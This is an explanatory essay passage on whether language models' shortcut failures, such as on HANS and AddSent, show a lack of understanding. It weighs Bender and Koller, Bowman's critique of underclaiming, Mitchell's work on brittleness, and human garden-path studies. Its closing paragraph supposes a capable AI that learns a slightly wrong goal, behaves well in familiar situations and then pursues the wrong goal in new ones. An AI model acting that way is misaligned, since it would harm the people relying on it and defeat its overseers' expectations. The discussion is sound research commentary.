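Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warned that models with 7 billion or more weights might work differently. They didn't trace every step from shared words to the answer "entailment". Nobody appears to have done that in a large prompted model, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's much better HANS scores come from the same kind of mechanism.

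## Do these failures show that models do not understand language?

BERT used the same word-matching heads for the overlap shortcut and for the better method that it sometimes learned on top of it. A model can therefore use a surface cue and still do part of the intended task. Many readers of the 2017–2020 tests drew a simpler conclusion, that the models did not understand language at all. Their argument has four steps:

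1. A model answers wrongly when a surface cue points the wrong way.
2. So it was relying on the cue.
3. So it did not understand the text.
4. So its right answers elsewhere are suspect too.

Heinzerling takes most of these steps in a 2019 essay in The Gradient. He argues that if an unrelated sentence changes a model's answer, the model isn't really understanding the question and has probably learned a rule about where names appear. He recommends assuming that a high-scoring model has learned nothing useful until someone proves otherwise, but adds that nobody is calling BERT useless. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes a framework for testing comprehension, reports that the critics Marcus and Davis also treat certain mistakes as signs that language models lack comprehension.

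### From the error to the cue

A wrong answer is good evidence that a model relies on a cue when the cue predicts that answer. On HANS, for example, BERT labeled nearly every pair an entailment, as the overlap rule predicts. A drop in score alone is weaker evidence, because anything that makes the input harder to process could cause one.

Changing a test can also introduce a new difficulty. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of her 2025 NeurIPS talk, Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Most infants then reached for the helper, which suggested they preferred helpful behaviour.

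In 2012, other researchers noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they varied which scenes included bouncing, the infants' choices seemed to follow the bouncing, which looked like a Clever Hans result. But the original study's first author replied that the new scenes differed in other small ways, which might have stopped infants from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. A 2024 replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

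Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back and forth. Altered datasets need the same scrutiny as the originals, since a model may fail on them for reasons the dataset makers didn't intend.

### What would count as understanding?

Suppose a model did rely on a cue. Whether it failed to understand the text depends on what understanding is. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give a definition. Meaning is a relation M between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey:

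M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the intention behind it. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants something to happen to a window, which is outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only to predict text never encounters anything outside language, so it can't learn how expressions relate to intentions.

They illustrate this with a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It listens to two English speakers' messages and learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, and when the other person describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't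 know what sticks or bears are.

Bender and Koller cite the failures of BERT on HANS and on Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments as warnings, but their conclusion would be the same for a text-only model that passed both tests. They also say their argument doesn't apply to systems trained on reading-comprehension data, because those datasets mark how pieces of text relate in meaning. A model might learn some aspects of meaning from that. Most of the systems that failed between 2017 and 2020 had this kind of training.

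The argument's predictions are less clear. Bender and Koller expect a text-only system to fail any sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But they also consider programs that learn to translate using only separate text in each language. They write that if these became as good as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Because they allow for that possibility, it's hard to say what a system could do with text that would count against their argument.

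Language researchers are divided on the broader question of whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a survey of 480 of them, reported in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no.

Some sceptics say that models learn the form of language without any experience of the world. A model can use the word "tickle", for example, but has never been tickled. Some also argue that fluent text misleads people into seeing a mind behind it, as happened with the simple 1960s chatbot Eliza. Other researchers hold that a word gets much of its meaning from its relations to other words and concepts, which a model can learn from text.

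Mitchell and Krakauer connect human understanding with concepts, meaning mental models that include causes and let people predict and explain new situations. They treat brittleness as a sign that AI systems lack this kind of understanding. But they ask whether "shortcut" will still be the right word if a model's statistical patterns eventually give it abilities equivalent to human understanding. The overlap rule was clearly a shortcut because it gave wrong answers on HANS, but it would be much harder to call a pattern a shortcut if it kept giving right answers on every new kind of test.

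### People read shallowly too

People who plainly understand English also misread sentences. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (2001), Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues showed students sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods." Linguists call these garden-path sentences because the beginning leads readers to a wrong interpretation. Most people first take "the deer" as what Bill hunted, then have to start again when they reach "ran."

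The researchers then asked, "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The sentence doesn't say that he did. Students reading at their own pace wrongly answered "yes" 36.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent for a control version, "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods". They were also confident in their wrong answers, rating their confidence at about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

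Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often repair only part of their first interpretation. They work out that the deer ran, but keep the idea that Bill was hunting it. The resulting "good enough" reading seems plausible but doesn't fit the grammar. When the deer "paced in the zoo" instead, making the hunt unlikely, wrong answers fell to 21.2 per cent. In a later eye-tracking study, *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (2013), Slattery, Sturt and colleagues attributed such errors to competition between the old and new interpretations.

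Some of these answers may be reasonable guesses. If a man is hunting and a deer runs off, he may well be hunting the deer. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, acknowledge that the strictly correct answer is "not necessarily", so they also used sentences like "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly." Without an object, "washed" means that the boy washed himself, so the answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is no. People still did significantly worse on this sentence than on "The dog barked loudly while the boy washed."

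Nobody concludes from this that the students don't understand English. Inferring a lack of understanding from a shallow reading therefore takes further evidence, such as how widespread the errors are or what kind they are. People correctly answered 95.4 per cent of simple questions about the same sentences, such as whether the dog barked. The human scores on AddSent and HANS show nothing like the models' systematic preference for the wrong answer.

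*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a short exam works for people because they tend to misunderstand a concept in familiar ways, which the questions can catch. A model that misunderstands it in some other way could pass the exam without grasping the concept. The paper reports that this was common even in models with high benchmark scores, and that models often held conflicting representations of the same idea.

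Models' errors on garden-path sentences do resemble people's. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, scored 93.7 per cent on the kinds that mainly strain memory or logic, but only 46.8 per cent on garden paths. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that a model can easily hold a long sentence in memory but, like a person, has trouble discarding a wrong interpretation.

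### Comparing people and machines fairly

In the same study, people averaged 28.3 per cent over the seven kinds of sentence, while GPT-5 averaged 65.6 per cent with low reasoning effort and about 89 per cent with high effort. But the people saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, and had five seconds to answer. If they ran out of time, the researchers counted the answer as wrong. GPT-5 received the whole sentence at once, along with worked examples of the task, so these scores don't show that it reads better than people.

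These conditions matter a great deal, as the two human experiments show for sentences like the one about the deer:

| Who answered, and how | Correct |
|---|---|
| Students reading at their own pace (2001) | 71% |
| Students seeing one word at a time (2001) | 56% |
| Online participants seeing one word at a time, with five seconds to answer (2025) | 13% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 32% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% |

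The comparison is rough because the sentences weren't all the same and the groups differed in other ways, but GPT-5 at low effort does much better than one group of people and much worse than another.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) sets out how to avoid such problems. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They seem to know that things fall, and drop the toys because they can't yet control their hands well.

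Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. One study took the second approach with an image classifier that had labelled a meaningless pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle". That label seems less absurd given that the classifier had to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

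A failure can also come from training that never required the right method. Image classifiers tended to identify a cat with elephant-textured skin as an elephant. When researchers retrained them on pictures where texture didn't help, the classifiers began to use shape. Firestone concludes that they had been able to use shape all along. BERT's failures on HANS look similar, since a few hundred extra examples taught it to detect when subject and object were swapped.

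Unfair testing doesn't explain every failure. Nine image networks stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, even after training on that task. Firestone argues that none of the three adjustments accounts for this failure, so the difference from people is probably deep. DA, the inference model with no information about word order, is a clear example of the same problem in language.

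Comparisons between models and people can also overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. That mistake is easy to make with a test that has no human score, such as NoisyBench.

### How far does one failure discredit the successes?

Some of BERT's failures cast much more doubt on its successes than others. On the argument task, BERT's accuracy fell to chance once Niven and Kao's mirrored dataset made the cues useless, so those cues explain nearly all of its original score.

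HANS is a different case because the strict overlap rule applies to too few MNLI examples to account for most of BERT's score there. Looser uses of overlap and give-away words in the hypotheses must have contributed, but BERT also got many examples right that those cues don't explain. HANS shows that MNLI didn't test something important, but not that the rest of BERT's correct answers were lucky.

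The last step of the argument therefore works only if someone has measured how much of the model's success the shortcut explains. Without that measurement, a failure is a good reason to check the model's successes but not to dismiss them.

### Old failures cited as current ones

By 2021, some researchers thought the field had become too pessimistic, including Samuel Bowman, who had led the creation of SNLI. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he uses "underclaiming" for research writing that implies the best systems are much less capable than they are.

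The first example is Jia and Liang's 2017 result, which predates pretrained models such as BERT. Later papers often cited it without mentioning which systems had failed. One award-winning 2020 paper used it to support a claim about how "current deep learning systems" behave on unfamiliar data. Bowman sets that beside these F1 scores:

| System | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
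| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT, base version | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet, base version | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Within two years, the gap between the AddSent score and a perfect one fell from 61 points to 31. Bowman says there was no reason to expect the newest systems to fail as often as those of 2017, or in the same way. That is fair, but XLNet still lost 20 points on AddSent and 12 on AddOneSent.

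The second example is what Bowman calls the long shadow of BERT. From a 2021 conference, he randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Readers of the literature would therefore compare the successes of the latest models with the failures of much older ones. The difference between old and new models could be large. On one test of working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance and its successor DeBERTa scored 96 per cent.

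Bowman also objects to how people cite ANLI and similar datasets, whose test examples all fooled a particular model. Similar models will score badly on them, whatever their general ability. Annotators often disagree about inference labels for good reasons, so someone could even build a test of this kind on which a careful person scored zero. Such datasets may still help to compare models, but a low score on one is weak evidence of how much a model can do.

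Bender and Koller's argument has also been miscited. Bowman accepts it under their definition of meaning, but notes that others cite it as if it were an experiment showing that particular models do badly at language tasks. One paper cited it as a reason to try a new training technique, even though that technique still used only text.

Bowman gives two reasons why this is harmful. One concerns systems already in use. Suppose a company's screening software works well for the company but treats some applicants unfairly. If researchers say the software doesn't understand language, the company, which can see that it works, may also ignore their accurate warnings about bias.

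The other is that governments and researchers need time to prepare for the effects of better language systems, and they are unlikely to use that time if experts tell them the technology barely works. Bowman expected such systems to disrupt education, medicine, law and other services, and to make surveillance and misinformation more effective. He also took seriously the possibility that far more capable systems could be catastrophic.

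The paper documents the misleading citations well, but it doesn't measure their effects or give evidence that a company ignored a warning or a government delayed its preparations because of them. Later results do support its warning about prediction. For example, anyone who had treated BERT's failure on passive sentences as a permanent limit of neural networks would have been wrong about GPT-4.

Bowman's remedy is for anyone reporting a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was built to trick it or a similar model. The rule covers only failures because developers try to preserve successes in each new model and fix failures.

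Mitchell's 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, shows why the rule is still useful. Mitchell cites the arithmetic problem about Oliver's small kiwis as evidence that AI is brittle, and reports that every model tested did substantially worse, but doesn't name the models. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers had added irrelevant details to see whether these would cause mistakes. The results may still hold for newer models, but someone would have to test them.

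### High scores cited as understanding

The opposite mistake, overstating what models can do, is at least as common. Bowman calls hype a serious problem too, citing a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation. Bender and Koller collected research papers that described BERT and similar models as understanding or comprehending text, and a company blog post that credited BERT with understanding the intent behind a search.

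Mitchell and Krakauer think test names like "reading comprehension" and "natural language inference" encourage people to assume that a system must comprehend and infer to get a high score. The argument task shows that it needn't. They also argue that larger models, with hundreds of billions of weights, can store patterns too subtle for people to notice, so a test that works well for people may not work for these models.

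Mitchell's talk describes a more recent test, in which her group gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and two others puzzles where a solver sees some grids of coloured squares change according to a rule, then applies the rule to a new grid. The models also described the rule in words. When their final grid was correct, they gave the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In the other cases, their rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. A model's description may not match what it did, but a score based only on the grids would not have shown this difference.

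In another experiment, Mitchell and a colleague changed a test on which GPT-3 had matched or beaten people. The original had questions such as how to change "pqrs" if "abc" becomes "abd". The new version used an alphabet with some letters in a different order, or symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and some later GPT models did much worse. By Bowman's rule, this result too applies only to those models.

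Mitchell goes further and says that benchmark scores rarely predict what a model can do in the real world, but her examples show only that they sometimes don't. A high score on fresh, carefully checked questions is good evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has the broader ability the test is named after.

Some people seem to hold both views. *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying in 2023 that a network trained to predict text learns "a world model". In autumn 2025, he said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The two statements are compatible, because a model could learn a good deal about the world and still apply that knowledge unreliably in unfamiliar situations.

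### Is AI dangerous because people trust it too much?

Critics often cite these failures to argue that the main danger of AI is that people trust it even though it's unreliable. Mitchell makes a version of this argument in an essay. In people, one skill usually predicts similar skills, but a model may solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. Mitchell adds that models don't reliably signal uncertainty. Users therefore can't easily guess which answers to check.

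This claim doesn't depend on whether models understand anything. Someone who relies on a model needs to know how often it will be wrong and how many of the errors they will catch. Suppose a share q of a person's documents contain misleading text. If the model gets a share t of those wrong and a share r of the others, its overall error rate is

E = qt + (1 − q)r

If 1 per cent of documents are misleading, and the model gets 30 per cent of those wrong but only 2 per cent of the rest, its overall error rate is about 2.3 per cent. Distractors then cause only a small part of the errors. But if an attacker adds misleading text to every document, the error rate rises to 30 per cent.

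A challenge set such as AddSent can estimate t, but only for the models tested, so the 2017 scores can't be used to estimate it for a model someone uses today. Current tests are more relevant, but their results vary widely with the model and the kind of added text. They also don't measure how common misleading text is in that person's work.

A more reliable model can leave more mistakes uncorrected if overtrust leads its users to catch a smaller share of them. If a model makes errors in a share E of its answers and the user catches a share c of those errors, the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is E(1 − c). For example, if a model makes errors in 3 per cent of its answers and a careful user catches 80 per cent of them, 0.6 per cent of the answers contain unnoticed errors. If a better model makes errors in only 1 per cent of its answers, but a user who has come to trust it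 catches just 10 per cent of them, the figure is 0.9 per cent.

The shortcut experiments don't show whether users trust models too much, because they measured the models' answers, not how users responded to them. Mitchell's essay makes a plausible case for overtrust but doesn't measure it either. Measuring it would require giving people a model's answers, some of them wrong, and counting how many errors they accept.

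Unreliability also doesn't rule out the dangers of capable AI that worried Bowman. For example, a powerful system could learn a slightly wrong version of its goal, behave well in familiar situations and then act on the wrong version in a new one. Such a system would have to be capable to do much damage, and it would fail in the same way as a model that relies on a shortcut.
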